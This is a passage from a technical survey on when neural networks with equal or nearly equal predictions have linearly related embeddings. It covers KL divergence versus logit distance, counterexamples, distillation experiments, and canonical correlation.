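A one-dimensional model's embedding is proportional to the last column, which never exceeds 2.20, while the log-odds of the topic grow without limit. The relation is therefore far from linear once the text makes the topic clear. The conditions exclude tokens as informative as these, but the relation is no closer to linear with less informative ones. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the log-odds of "goal" would never exceed 0.20. The embedding still rises with the probability of sport, so a linear probe could separate the two topics perfectly. Linear separability is therefore much weaker evidence of a linear relation to log posteriors than it seems.

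Even an exact formula would not guarantee that a probe could recover all the log posteriors. Twenty independent binary concepts have more than a million combinations, so A would compress more than a million log posteriors into a few thousand coordinates.

### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues first simulated concepts with random dependencies and trained models to predict masked parts of the resulting data. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. The theory predicts this because more observed variables determine the concepts better.

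Tests on language models check a consequence of the formula, because nobody has a list of the true concepts behind real text. If two texts differ in one binary concept, their embeddings should differ along a direction specific to that concept, and a probe for the concept should respond to that direction. Liu and colleagues took 27 such pairs from Park and colleagues. They computed the difference between the embeddings in each pair, trained a linear classifier for each concept, rescaled all the vectors to length 1, and took the dot product of every difference with every classifier's weights. For Pythia and Llama-2 models, the resulting table was close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 where the difference and classifier were for the same concept and lower values elsewhere. They also report consistent results for Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

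We would expect much of this pattern even without latent variables, because the researchers trained the classifiers on the same pairs that supplied the differences, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The rescaling turns the inner products into cosines, so two models with identical predictions could give different tables.

The formula also suggests a way to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which decompose embeddings into features meant to be interpretable. For each concept, Liu and colleagues looked for the feature that best matched the concept's probability as estimated by a trained probe. On three Pythia models, the average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder. But the probe stands in for the true concept, so the correlation measures agreement between two ways of reading the same embeddings.

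### When the assumed process is wrong

Learned representations can be stable even if the assumed process is false. Nelson and colleagues discuss masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The visible parts don't fully determine the hidden ones, so no network reconstructs the image perfectly. Separate training runs might still converge on the same representation, which might match the latent variables of a process resembling the true one. In the regression example, the fitted line is at least the closest line to the true curve. For the autoencoder, Nelson and colleagues have no measure of how close the recovered process is to the real one, and they say their theory doesn't cover this case.

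Instead of clusters, their own recovery theorem assumes that the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, that the function generating the data roughly preserves small distances, and that the network reconstructs its inputs perfectly. We can check the assumption about distances for simple images. When a white square moves across a black frame, each small step changes the same number of pixels, wherever the square is. If the square's size can also vary, that number depends on the size, and the assumption holds only approximately.

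Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image sets with known factors and applied ICA to the embeddings. They measured modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor. ICA raised average modularity from 0.39 to 0.65, but only from 0.42 to 0.44 on photographs of a real robot.

### Doing without latent variables

Marconato and colleagues ask which linear properties all models with the same predictions must share, such as the parallel steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "luckiest". They don't assume any latent variables, and we can check for these properties in a model's outputs without deciding what concepts exist. But this approach doesn't explain why text has such a regularity. Liu and colleagues explain it by proposing that both pairs differ in the same concept.

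Suitable latent variables are too easy to find. For any distribution that a softmax model can express, the coordinates of the model's own embedding are variables in which the log-ratios are linear. The assumption is therefore a substantial claim about the world only if we can identify the latent variables independently, for example by measuring where an object stands. Researchers can do this for rendered scenes, where they set the variables themselves, but not for most photographs or for text. In those cases, the agnostic position gives up little that anyone can currently test. Reizinger and colleagues call for realistic images with fully specified latent variables. Testing their theorem would also require labels that depend on all of those variables, unlike the shape labels in dSprites.

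## Why nearly equal predictions can come with different representations

The identifiability theorem assumes that two models assign exactly the same probabilities, which separate training runs never do. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared training runs of the language model Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed. Loss spiked in two of the runs during training, and their final output distributions were significantly further in KL divergence from those of the other runs.

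The theorem's conclusion does not hold, even approximately, for all models whose predictions are nearly equal. In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any tolerance above zero, there are two models whose predictions have an average KL divergence below it but whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

The reason is that, on each input x, the KL divergence from model p to model p′ weights every label's error by the label's probability under p:

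Σ_y p(y|x) [log p(y|x) − log p′(y|x)]

The proof of the theorem does not weight the log-ratios by probability. A label with a probability of one in a million barely affects the divergence, but it provides a linear equation for the embedding, just as a likely label does.

### Swapping two labels

One example is a model with four labels and two-dimensional representations, in which every unembedding has the same length ρ. A second model, called the permuted model, swaps the positions of the labels truck and boat.

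| Label | Original model | Permuted model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | ρ(1, 0) | ρ(1, 0) |
| Dog | ρ(0, 1) | ρ(0, 1) |
| Truck | ρ(−1, 0) | ρ(0, −1) |
| Boat | ρ(0, −1) | ρ(−1, 0) |

Every embedding has length 1 and points closer to its own label's unembedding than to any other. In the permuted model, the embeddings of truck and boat photographs move with their labels' unembeddings. If a truck photograph's embedding is 20 degrees from the truck unembedding in the original model, it is 20 degrees from the new truck unembedding in the permuted model, on the same side. The embeddings of cat and dog photographs stay the same.

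Suppose this truck photograph lies on the side towards dog in the original model. In the permuted model, truck's neighbour on that side is boat. At ρ = 3, both models give truck a probability of 0.84, but the original gives dog 0.14 and boat 0.02, while the permuted model gives boat 0.14 and dog 0.003. The KL divergence for this photograph is 0.495. At ρ = 18, both models give truck a probability of 0.99998, and the divergence is 0.0005.

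The difference between the models in dog's log-ratio to truck grows from 3.8 at ρ = 3 to 23.1 at ρ = 18. But dog's probability in the original model falls to about 0.00002, so this large difference has almost no weight.

The general proof works in the same way. If the embedding has length c, no logit can exceed cρ in size, so the bracket in the formula for the divergence is at most 4cρ. Let m be the amount by which the cosine for the winning label exceeds the cosine for some other label. The other label's probability is then at most exp(−cρm), and its term in the sum is at most

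4cρ · exp(−cρm)

which tends to zero as ρ grows, because the exponential shrinks faster than ρ increases. The winning label's term also vanishes, because both models give that label a probability close to 1.

The embeddings don't change as ρ grows, so they get no closer to being linearly related. In the example, a linear map from the original embeddings to the permuted ones would have to leave a cat photograph at (1, 0) and a dog photograph at (0, 1) where they are. Only the identity does that, and the identity can't turn the truck photographs by 90 degrees, as the permutation does. Nielsen and colleagues use a different argument, which also rules out continuous nonlinear maps. They place dog and truck photographs arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two labels. The permutation leaves the dog photographs there and moves the truck photographs 90 degrees away, so the map would have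 to send arbitrarily close points to points about 90 degrees apart, which a continuous map can't do.

Inputs close to a boundary are a problem for the other half of the claim, however. The proof assumes that if the divergence goes to zero on every input as ρ grows, the average does too. This is true for any finite dataset, but it can fail when the inputs fill the space right up to the boundaries, because some predictions there remain uncertain even when ρ is very large. If the embeddings in the example covered the circle evenly, the average divergence would level off at about 0.66. The theorem still holds because it requires only that suitable pairs of models exist, and such a pair can be constructed by leaving a gap between the clusters.

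The theorem requires a dimension d of at least 2 and at least d + 1 labels. With exactly d + 1 labels, Nielsen and colleagues move one unembedding to an unoccupied position instead of exchanging two.

### How different the embeddings can become

We can measure the linear agreement between two representations by their mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when they are linear transforms of each other and 0 when no linear function of one correlates with any linear function of the other. Suppose that every photograph in the four-label example lies exactly in its label's direction and that the labels are equally common. Along the diagonal (1, 1), both models have cats and dogs on one side and trucks and boats on the other, so the correlation is 1. Along (1, −1), the correlation is 0. A single swap therefore lowers the mean from 1 to 0.5.

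Other permutations leave no linear correlation between the two models' representations. For example, if the first model places five labels at the corners of a regular pentagon, and the second places them at the same corners in the order in which one draws a five-pointed star, the mean canonical correlation is exactly 0.

Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models in two dimensions. For the first model, they spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle and sampled embeddings closer in angle to their own label's unembedding than to any other. They built the second model by permuting the labels together with their embeddings. They then increased ρ.

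| Unembedding length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

At a divergence of 0.0001, someone who saw only labels drawn from one of the two models would typically need tens of thousands of them to be confident which model had produced them. Yet the two models' embeddings have practically no linear relation at any value of ρ.

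### Near-optimal loss without a shared optimum

Researchers usually compare networks that were each trained on data, not trained to match one another. Nielsen and colleagues therefore add a corollary for datasets in which every input has only one label, as in most image classification benchmarks. They show that two models can both get arbitrarily close to zero cross-entropy loss on such data while their embeddings remain far from linearly equivalent.

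When each input has one certain label, the labels have zero entropy and the loss is −log p(y|x) for the correct label. In the same construction, the loss for the truck photograph is 0.175 at ρ = 3 and 0.00002 at ρ = 18 in both models. If a model ranks the correct label first on every input, we can bring its loss as close to zero as we like by lengthening its unembeddings. We can therefore infer from a loss near zero that the model separates the classes, but not how it arranges them.

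No model minimises this loss, because longer vectors always lower it, as in the three-context example with probabilities of 1 and 0. The two networks therefore have no shared optimum to which the exact theorem could apply.

Penalising long vectors would create a minimum, but it would not necessarily determine how the classes are arranged. The original and permuted models have vectors of the same lengths and the same loss at every ρ, so the penalty would be the same for both. Real ambiguity in the data could determine the arrangement. If some photographs had a 70 per cent chance of being trucks and a 30 per cent chance of being dogs, a good model would have to reproduce those odds, and it could do so most easily if truck and dog were neighbours.

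Nielsen and colleagues conclude that results such as Reizinger and colleagues' recovery theorem may need further assumptions to guarantee similar representations in practice. This fits the poor recovery that Reizinger and colleagues saw with tight clusters, where nearly every input had an almost certain label.

### Ten classifiers trained on the same photographs

The construction proves that dissimilar models exist, but Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They looked for the same pattern in real networks by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They made the embedding two-dimensional so that they could plot it, and a small second network computed the unembeddings. They repeated the training with ten random seeds.

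The photographs of each class formed a cluster, and the order of the clusters varied between runs. In all ten runs, automobiles were next to trucks and cats were next to dogs. Airplanes were next to birds in five runs, and frogs came between them in four others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so similar that placing them apart would hurt performance, while the remaining classes can go in several equally good places.

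In one pair of runs, trucks lie between automobiles and ships in the first run and between automobiles and horses in the second.

| Comparison of the two runs | Value |
|---|---|
| Test loss | 1.19 and 1.18 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.55 |
| KL divergence, in the two directions | 1.13 and 1.12 |

The losses are nearly identical, but the canonical correlation is far below 1, and the clusters differ as we would expect from the construction.

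But the predictions of these two networks are not close. Their KL divergence of 1.13 is larger than the 0.8866 at the top of the simulation table, and about ten thousand times the value at the bottom. The loss is also not near its limit of zero, since guessing evenly among ten classes would give 2.30. Nielsen and colleagues describe the two distributions as close in KL divergence, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The experiment shows that permutation arises in trained networks, but not that networks with nearly equal predictions can have different embeddings. Because the KL divergence is an average, it also doesn't show whether the two networks disagree moderately on most photographs or strongly on a few.

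It also matters that the embedding has only two dimensions. In a plane, ten clusters must lie in some order around the origin, and changing the order generally breaks any linear relation. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, where ten cluster centres need not lie in any order. If they span nine dimensions around their mean, a linear map and a shift can carry them to any other arrangement of ten centres. Permuting whole clusters would then preserve the linear relation between the centres, though the photographs within each cluster could still be arranged differently. Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks with three and five dimensions, which are still too few for a linear map and a shift to produce every rearrangement of ten clusters. Across two, three and five dimensions, they found pairs of networks with similar losses and dissimilar embeddings, as well as pairs with less similar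 losses and more similar embeddings. In separate experiments on artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar representations.

### What carries over to language models

A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so permuting its tokens would generally break the linear relation, as it does in two dimensions. Most tokens are also very improbable in any given context, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that this can lead to dissimilar embeddings.

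KL divergence does little to constrain the log-probabilities of such tokens. Suppose two models have a divergence of 0.01 in some context. A token with a probability of 0.3 in the first model must have a probability between about 0.24 and 0.37 in the second, so its log-probability can change by at most 0.23. A token with a probability of one in a million could rise to about 0.01, which adds 9 to its log-probability. Its log-probability could also fall by about 10,000.

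Suppose a context has twenty plausible next tokens. A small divergence fixes their log-ratios fairly precisely. If we hold the unembeddings fixed, this tightly constrains the embedding in at most 19 directions (out of 768 in the smallest GPT-2). The logits of all other tokens only have to stay low. Tens of thousands of these limits may confine the embedding to a small region without determining it exactly.

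Contexts with several plausible tokens make the permutation construction harder, because it needs every input to have one dominant output. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely after some text, the text's embedding must give both of them high logits, so we can't move the two tokens apart as freely as we moved truck and boat. Language contains many such contexts, and they link most common words, directly or through other words. Links that depend on rare contexts constrain the embeddings less. Suppose two tokens are equally likely in one context in a million, and the second model makes one of them e¹⁰ times as likely as the other. The divergence in that context is about 4.3, but it adds only 0.0000043 to the average.

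*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) defines convergence between runs as the negative of their expected KL divergence. Averaging over contexts can hide variation between them, so the paper also measures convergence separately for groups of tokens, such as nouns, verbs and function words.

Training data resemble the one-label case more than language itself does. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) treats the data as a list of distinct contexts, each with a distribution over next tokens that is mostly zeros. Some zeros mark tokens that can't follow the context, and others arise only because the sample is finite. A long passage seldom occurs twice in a corpus, so the data usually contain only one continuation for it, even where several were possible. A model that fitted every such continuation perfectly would be in the situation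 the corollary describes, where the loss is near zero but has no minimum to reach.

Training may nevertheless favour one arrangement over the others. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) presents a theory in which contexts that allow similar sets of next words acquire increasingly aligned embeddings, regardless of how often each word follows. The theory predicts this geometry from the data alone. If it describes real language models well, two runs on the same corpus should tend towards the same arrangement, and arbitrary permutations of the tokens should be rare. In practice, models with a low KL divergence between them would then have similar embeddings, but the similarity would result from how training works rather than from the low divergence.

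Nielsen and colleagues did not test their construction on language models, so we don't know how often language model training produces such pairs. Their theorem shows that a small KL divergence alone does not guarantee similar representations. It does not rule out a guarantee based on a distance that gives improbable tokens as much weight as likely ones, and they prove a result of this kind in their 2026 paper.

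## Kinds of closeness that do guarantee similar representations

A distance between two models' predictions can guarantee similar embeddings only if it accounts for differences on improbable labels, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. These differences matter because we recover the embeddings from the labels' log-ratios, and a given change in a log-ratio shifts the recovered embedding by the same amount however unlikely the label is.

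### Log-ratios on a common scale

In their 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues propose the log-likelihood variance distance, which doesn't weight errors by probability. It starts from each label's log-ratio to the reference label, divided by the standard deviation of that log-ratio across inputs. Let G again hold d unembedding differences as its columns, so that Gᵀf(x) is the list of log-ratios, and let S be the diagonal matrix of their standard deviations. If e(x) is the difference between the two models' scaled log-ratios, then

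S⁻¹Gᵀf(x) = S′⁻¹G′ᵀf′(x) + e(x)

and solving for f(x) gives

f(x) = G⁻ᵀSS′⁻¹G′ᵀf′(x) + G⁻ᵀS e(x).

The first term is a linear function of the other model's embedding, so any departure from a linear relation must come from the second term. If e(x) is the same for every input, the embeddings are related by a linear map plus a constant shift. The more e(x) varies across inputs, the further the embeddings can be from that relation, so the distance uses variances.

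Nielsen and colleagues prove that if two models are within ε of each other in this distance, their representations differ by at most 2dε on a dissimilarity measure defined in the same paper, where d is the dimension of the representations. The guarantee is therefore weaker for wider representations. With the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, a distance of 0.001 gives an upper bound of about 1.5.

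Nielsen and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on artificial data. As the networks became wider, the mean and variance of the distance between their predictions fell, and their representations became more alike. The theorem links these two trends only where the distance is small enough for the bound to be informative. It doesn't explain why wider networks make closer predictions, but Nielsen and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the inductive biases of larger models.

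### The logit distance

The distance that Nielsen and colleagues introduced in 2026 is simpler. Shift each model's unembeddings so that they sum to zero, which changes no prediction, and let u(x) be the resulting list of k logits. The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between the two lists:

d_logit² = E_x ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

For a single input, the squared distance is the sum of squared differences between the models' log-ratios over all ordered pairs of labels, divided by 2k. Every pair has equal weight, so if one token's log-probability falls by 9 and the others hardly change, the squared distance rises by about 81, whether the token was common or rare.

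In the example where truck and boat are swapped, lengthening the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduces the KL divergence for the truck photograph from 0.495 to 0.0005 but increases the distance between the two models' logits from 4.7 to 28.3.

Closeness in logits implies closeness in KL divergence, because the squared logit distance is at least twice the divergence. The converse holds only under further assumptions.

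### From close logits to correlated embeddings

The main guarantee is a lower bound on the mean canonical correlation between the two models' embeddings:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d_logit² / (d μ_d)

μ_d is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits. The matrix is k × k, but its rank is at most d because the logits are linear functions of a d-dimensional embedding. So μ_d is the smallest variance of the logits along the d principal directions in which they can vary, and the theorem assumes that it isn't zero.

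To derive the bound, we project the first model's logits onto the d eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and divide each projection by its standard deviation. This gives d uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, which contain the same information as the embedding up to a linear map and a shift. We then apply the same projection and division to the second model's logits and use the result to predict the first model's coordinates. Dividing by the standard deviations magnifies squared errors by at most 1/μ_d, so the total squared error of this prediction, after correcting for any constant shift, is at most d_logit²/μ_d.

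The second model's logits are linear in its own embedding, so this is one linear prediction from f′(x), and the best one can only do better. The error of the best linear prediction is d − Σρᵢ², where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations between the two embeddings. Therefore

d − Σρᵢ² ≤ d_logit² / μ_d

and dividing by d bounds the average of the ρᵢ² from below. Each ρᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is at least as large as its square, so the same bound holds for the average of the ρᵢ.

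The smallest eigenvalue appears because all of the error might fall in the weakest direction. Suppose d = 2, the logits have variances of 4 and 0.04 in their two directions, and the squared logit distance is 0.02. The bound is then 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. If the weaker direction had a variance of 1, the same distance would give a bound of 0.99. This makes μ_d a quantitative version of the diversity condition. A model whose logits barely vary in some direction still satisfies the condition, but its predictions must agree very closely with another model's for the bound to be informative about that direction.

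GPT-2 violates the assumption because its final normalisation confines the embeddings to a flat space of d − 1 dimensions, which makes μ_d zero. In an appendix, Nielsen and colleagues avoid this problem by using second moments, which don't subtract the mean. The appendix version also covers models of different widths.

The same bound holds for the unembeddings. But even perfect correlations for both embeddings and unembeddings don't imply equal predictions, because the two linear maps might be unrelated, as when we double every embedding and leave the unembeddings unchanged.

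### A dissimilarity that includes the unembeddings

Nielsen and colleagues connect the two maps using the matrix A = G⁻ᵀG′ᵀ from the identifiability proof. When two models' predictions are close but not equal, each choice of a reference label and d other labels gives a slightly different A and a different error. The linear identifiability dissimilarity, d_rep, is the root mean square of ‖f(x) − Af′(x)‖ over all inputs, reference labels and sets of d other labels. The paper assumes that G is invertible for every such choice of labels, which is a stronger assumption than diversity.

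This measure is zero exactly when the logit distance is zero. To bound it in general, multiply the error by Gᵀ:

Gᵀ(f(x) − Af′(x)) = Gᵀf(x) − G′ᵀf′(x)

The right-hand side is the difference between the models' log-ratios for the chosen labels. Undoing the multiplication by Gᵀ magnifies this difference by at most 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices G. Averaging over the choices gives

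d_rep ≤ √(2d/(k − 1)) · d_logit / σ

The definition is better suited to proofs than to measurement. Seven labels in two dimensions allow 105 choices, but 100 labels in 50 dimensions allow about 5 × 10³⁰. With so many choices, some G is likely to be nearly singular, which makes σ tiny and the bound loose. d_rep also depends on the coordinates of the first model. Doubling all its embeddings and halving its unembeddings leaves its predictions unchanged but doubles d_rep. We can therefore compare several models with one reference model, but we can't tell from a value of 50 on one dataset and 3,000 on another which pair of models is more alike.

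### Which linear probes carry over

A concept in this theory assigns each input a probability distribution over a few values, such as the possible colours of a bird's crest. It is linearly encoded if a linear probe followed by a softmax reproduces those probabilities exactly. Nielsen and colleagues show that if two models have close logits, a concept linearly encoded in one is approximately linearly encoded in the other.

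Since the unembeddings span the space, we can write the weights of each probe as a combination of unembeddings. Let the matrix B hold the coefficients. The probe's scores are then Bᵀu(x) plus a constant, so we can build a probe for the second model by applying the same coefficients to its logits. The two sets of scores differ by Bᵀ(u(x) − u′(x)). As the KL divergence is at most half the squared difference in scores, the best probe on the second model has a divergence from the true concept of at most

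½ ‖B‖² d_logit²

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which Bᵀ can stretch a vector.

If a probe distinguishes two values by comparing the logits of two tokens, ‖B‖ is 1 and the concept transfers well. A concept encoded in a direction where the unembeddings hardly differ needs large coefficients, which weaken the guarantee. The two embeddings can have different widths because the construction passes through the logits.

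### How small the KL divergence would have to be

KL divergence does bound the logit distance if no probability is too small. Suppose that both models give every label a probability of at least τ on every input, with τ below 1/3. For one input, let p and q be the two distributions and rᵢ = pᵢ/qᵢ. Because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, we can write the divergence as

KL = Σ qᵢ φ(rᵢ), with φ(r) = r log r − r + 1.

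The function φ is zero at r = 1 and positive elsewhere. Nielsen and colleagues prove that log² r ≤ 4 log²τ · φ(r) whenever r is at least τ. Summing over the labels gives

Σ log² rᵢ ≤ 4 log²τ · Σ φ(rᵢ) ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · Σ qᵢ φ(rᵢ)

The last step multiplies each term by qᵢ/τ, which is at least 1. This is where the damaging factor 1/τ enters, as the price of removing the weights qᵢ from the divergence. The sum on the left is at least the squared distance between the centred logits, since centring only subtracts the mean difference. Averaging over inputs, we get

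d_logit² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) · KL

The table shows what this requires in practice.

| Smallest probability τ | Factor | KL divergence that keeps the squared logit distance under 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212 | 0.0047 |
| 0.01, the most that 100 labels allow | 8,483 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00002, the most that 50,000 tokens allow | 23 million | 0.00000004 |
| One in a billion | 1.7 trillion | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The value of τ in the third row is already too large for a language model that has learned anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can equal 0.00002 only if the model gives every token the same probability in every context.

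With 50,000 tokens, a squared logit distance of 1 allows a typical error of only 0.004 per logit. The correlation bound requires the squared distance to be below dμ_d, which can't exceed the total variance of the logits. If each logit had a standard deviation of 2 across contexts, that total would be 200,000. With τ = 10⁻⁹, the KL divergence would then have to be below about 10⁻⁷ for the bound to guarantee any correlation, even if the variance were spread evenly over all d directions.

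The factor 1/τ is necessary. If one model gives two labels probabilities 2τ and 1 − 2τ, and another gives them τ and 1 − τ, then for small τ the squared distance between the centred logits is about 0.24, while the KL divergence is about 0.39τ. Any valid factor must therefore be at least about 0.6/τ. The symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem, because it also shrinks in proportion to τ.

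The lower bound τ is equivalent to a bound on the lengths of the embeddings and unembeddings, at least for diverse models, so some positive τ exists for any trained network on a finite dataset. But τ can be so small that the inequality is very loose. In the truck example, when the unembeddings have length 18, the smallest probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The inequality then allows a squared logit distance of about 10¹⁵, while the actual value is 800.

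### Training one network to match another's logits

The choice of distance matters in practice for knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. The standard method minimises the KL divergence from the teacher to the student. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with minimising the squared logit distance and with minimising the sum of absolute differences between logits. The absolute version tends to be more stable in training, and it also controls the logit distance with a factor of only 2|log τ|, which is 41 when the smallest probability τ is one in a billion.

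The experiments used three datasets. The first was artificial, with two-dimensional inputs, seven labels and d = 2. The second was CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, with d = 50 and ResNets of different sizes as teacher and student. The third was SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in 33 classes, with d = 10. Each SUB image also has one of 33 attributes, such as a crest of a particular colour, and the teacher learned to encode both class and attribute. Each dataset had five teachers, and each teacher had five students per method. The values below are averages on test data.

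| Dataset | Training target | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy | d_rep | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 0.999 | – | 49.5 | 0.580 |
| Artificial | Absolute logit difference | 0.999 | – | 1.44 | 0.999 |
| Artificial | Squared logit distance | 0.999 | – | 0.20 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | – | 87.6 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit difference | 0.492 | – | 4.56 | 0.767 |
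| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit distance | 0.493 | – | 0.66 | 0.763 |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 3,100 | 0.42 |
| SUB | Absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.75 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| SUB | Squared logit distance | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 0.99 |

On SUB, the three kinds of student classify birds about equally well, and slightly better than their teacher, whose accuracy is 91 per cent. But linear classifiers trained on the KL students' embeddings identify the attribute only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 3 per cent for guessing. The logit students keep most of the teacher's attribute accuracy, even though no student's training target includes attributes. This is possible because 33 logits are more than enough to determine a 10-dimensional embedding up to a linear map, provided that the student matches the logits of improbable classes as well as likely ones.

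The result held for narrower students. With embeddings of two to ten dimensions, the logit students had high canonical correlations at every width and improved as they widened. The KL students soon matched the teacher's label accuracy, but their attribute accuracy and correlations stayed low.

These results are good evidence for logit matching as a training method. They are weaker evidence that representations can differ when KL divergence is small, because on the artificial data and on SUB, the students trained on logits also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the KL students having minimized KL divergence less well. A better test would compare students with equal KL divergence from the teacher but different logit distances.

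Matching every logit can also make the student copy noise, because the teacher's logits for very unlikely labels may be mostly noise. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and haven't yet tested the method on language models, which have tens of thousands of unlikely labels in every context.

### Slack in other assumptions

Besides the closeness of predictions, we might relax an assumption about how the data are generated. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) does this for nonlinear ICA. If the mixing function preserved distances exactly, it could only move the source space rigidly or bend it without stretching, and linear methods could complete the recovery of the sources. As Nelson and colleagues describe the result, the true sources are still nearly recoverable if the function nearly preserves distances on average. The error bound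 is also an average, so the error may be larger for individual inputs.

Nelson and colleagues add a similar tolerance to their definition of statistical identifiability. They call a representation nearly identifiable if a transformation from the group brings one minimiser's representation within ε of the other's on almost every input. The tolerance applies only to the representations, so both networks must still reach the exact minimum on unlimited data. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect training to later work. Their theory therefore complements the logit distance, which makes no assumption about how either model was trained.

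### Layers before the last

Near-identifiability is meant to reach hidden layers, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Let r(x) be the output of a hidden layer and let h be the rest of the network, so that the final output is h(r(x)). Nelson and colleagues assume that different minimisers have exactly the same final output. They also assume that h is smooth and invertible on its range, that the hidden representations fill a convex region, and that h changes the distance between nearby points by a factor between 1/(1 + L) and 1 + L. Two networks' hidden representations then agree up to a rigid motion, with an error of at most

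ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the region and c depends only on its dimension.

The proof constructs a map T from one hidden representation to the other by going forward through h in the first network to the common output, then backward through h′ in the second. Each step distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so T distorts them by at most (1 + L)², which exceeds 1 by 2L + L². Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä proved in 2001 that a map that nearly preserves distances must be close to one that preserves them exactly. The earlier example of a hidden layer with cubed coordinates fails the condition on L, because the cube roots that follow stretch distances near zero without limit.

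The guarantee is very demanding because the constant c is large, about 18.8 in three dimensions and no smaller in higher ones. If the later layers change distances by at most 1 per cent, the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole representation, which rules out almost nothing. The permitted error falls below one diameter only if L is under about 0.0014.

The premise about outputs is reasonable for autoencoders. Squared error has a unique best prediction, the conditional mean, so two minimisers reconstruct the same image. Nelson and colleagues also apply the theorem to classifiers and GPT models, treating the last layer before the logits as the final output. The argument has a gap in these cases, because the outputs of two minimisers at that layer match only up to an invertible linear map, which can distort distances by any amount.

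The two-dimensional models 1 and 2 are a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose each model has an added hidden layer, which the remaining layer copies unchanged. Copying preserves distances exactly, so L = 0, and the theorem would imply that the two hidden layers agree up to a rigid motion. But the matrix relating them has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), so it is not a rigid motion.

We can repair the argument by taking the centred logits as the final output, since models with equal predictions agree on those exactly. The later layers then include the unembedding matrix, which must also nearly preserve distances. Alternatively, we can keep the last embedding as the output and accept agreement up to a linear map and a shift. But if the hidden layer has the same width as the last one, a small L means that the layers in between do little more than rotate their input. The hidden layer's near-identifiability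 would then follow from that of the last layer, and we would learn little from it about a transformer whose later layers change their input substantially.

Nelson and colleagues tested the role of L with small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. They used orthogonal weight matrices and an activation function that multiplies negative inputs by α, so the three-layer decoder could distort distances by at most a factor of 1/α³. Pairs of autoencoders with less distortion had more similar hidden representations after the best rigid alignment, as the theorem predicts.

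They concede that the condition is hard to check for large pretrained networks, and they measured alignment directly. In one pair of masked autoencoders, the best rigid map left an average error of 0.109 of the diameter, and the best linear map reduced it to 0.036. For two ResNet-18 classifiers, the errors were 0.206 and 0.175. A linear map therefore relates the autoencoders' representations much more closely than the rigid map the theorem describes. This is consistent with the theorem, which could permit errors far larger than either figure, but it suggests that some other property of the training or data accounts for most of the agreement.

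## Testing the prediction with canonical correlation and kernel alignment

If two trained networks come close to meeting the theorem's conditions, a single linear map should approximately convert one network's embeddings into the other's. Researchers often compute a similarity score instead of fitting that map. Two common scores, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), can give opposite results for the same pair of models.

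Both scores compare two models' embeddings of the same n inputs. Let the rows of X be one model's embeddings and the rows of Y the other's, with the mean of each column subtracted in both matrices. This centering makes both scores ignore constant shifts, which the theorem allows only for models with output biases.

### What each score ignores

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the first model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second model's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs:

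ρ₁ = max corr(Xw, Yv), over all weights w and v

Canonical correlation analysis then repeats the search among sums that are uncorrelated with the ones already found, until it has one correlation for each dimension of the narrower model. The average of these is the mean canonical correlation. If an invertible matrix relates the two representations, every weighted sum in one model equals some weighted sum in the other, so all the correlations are 1. Conversely, if two models have the same width and all their correlations are 1, each representation is a linear function of the other on those inputs. The theorem predicts this relation for embeddings.

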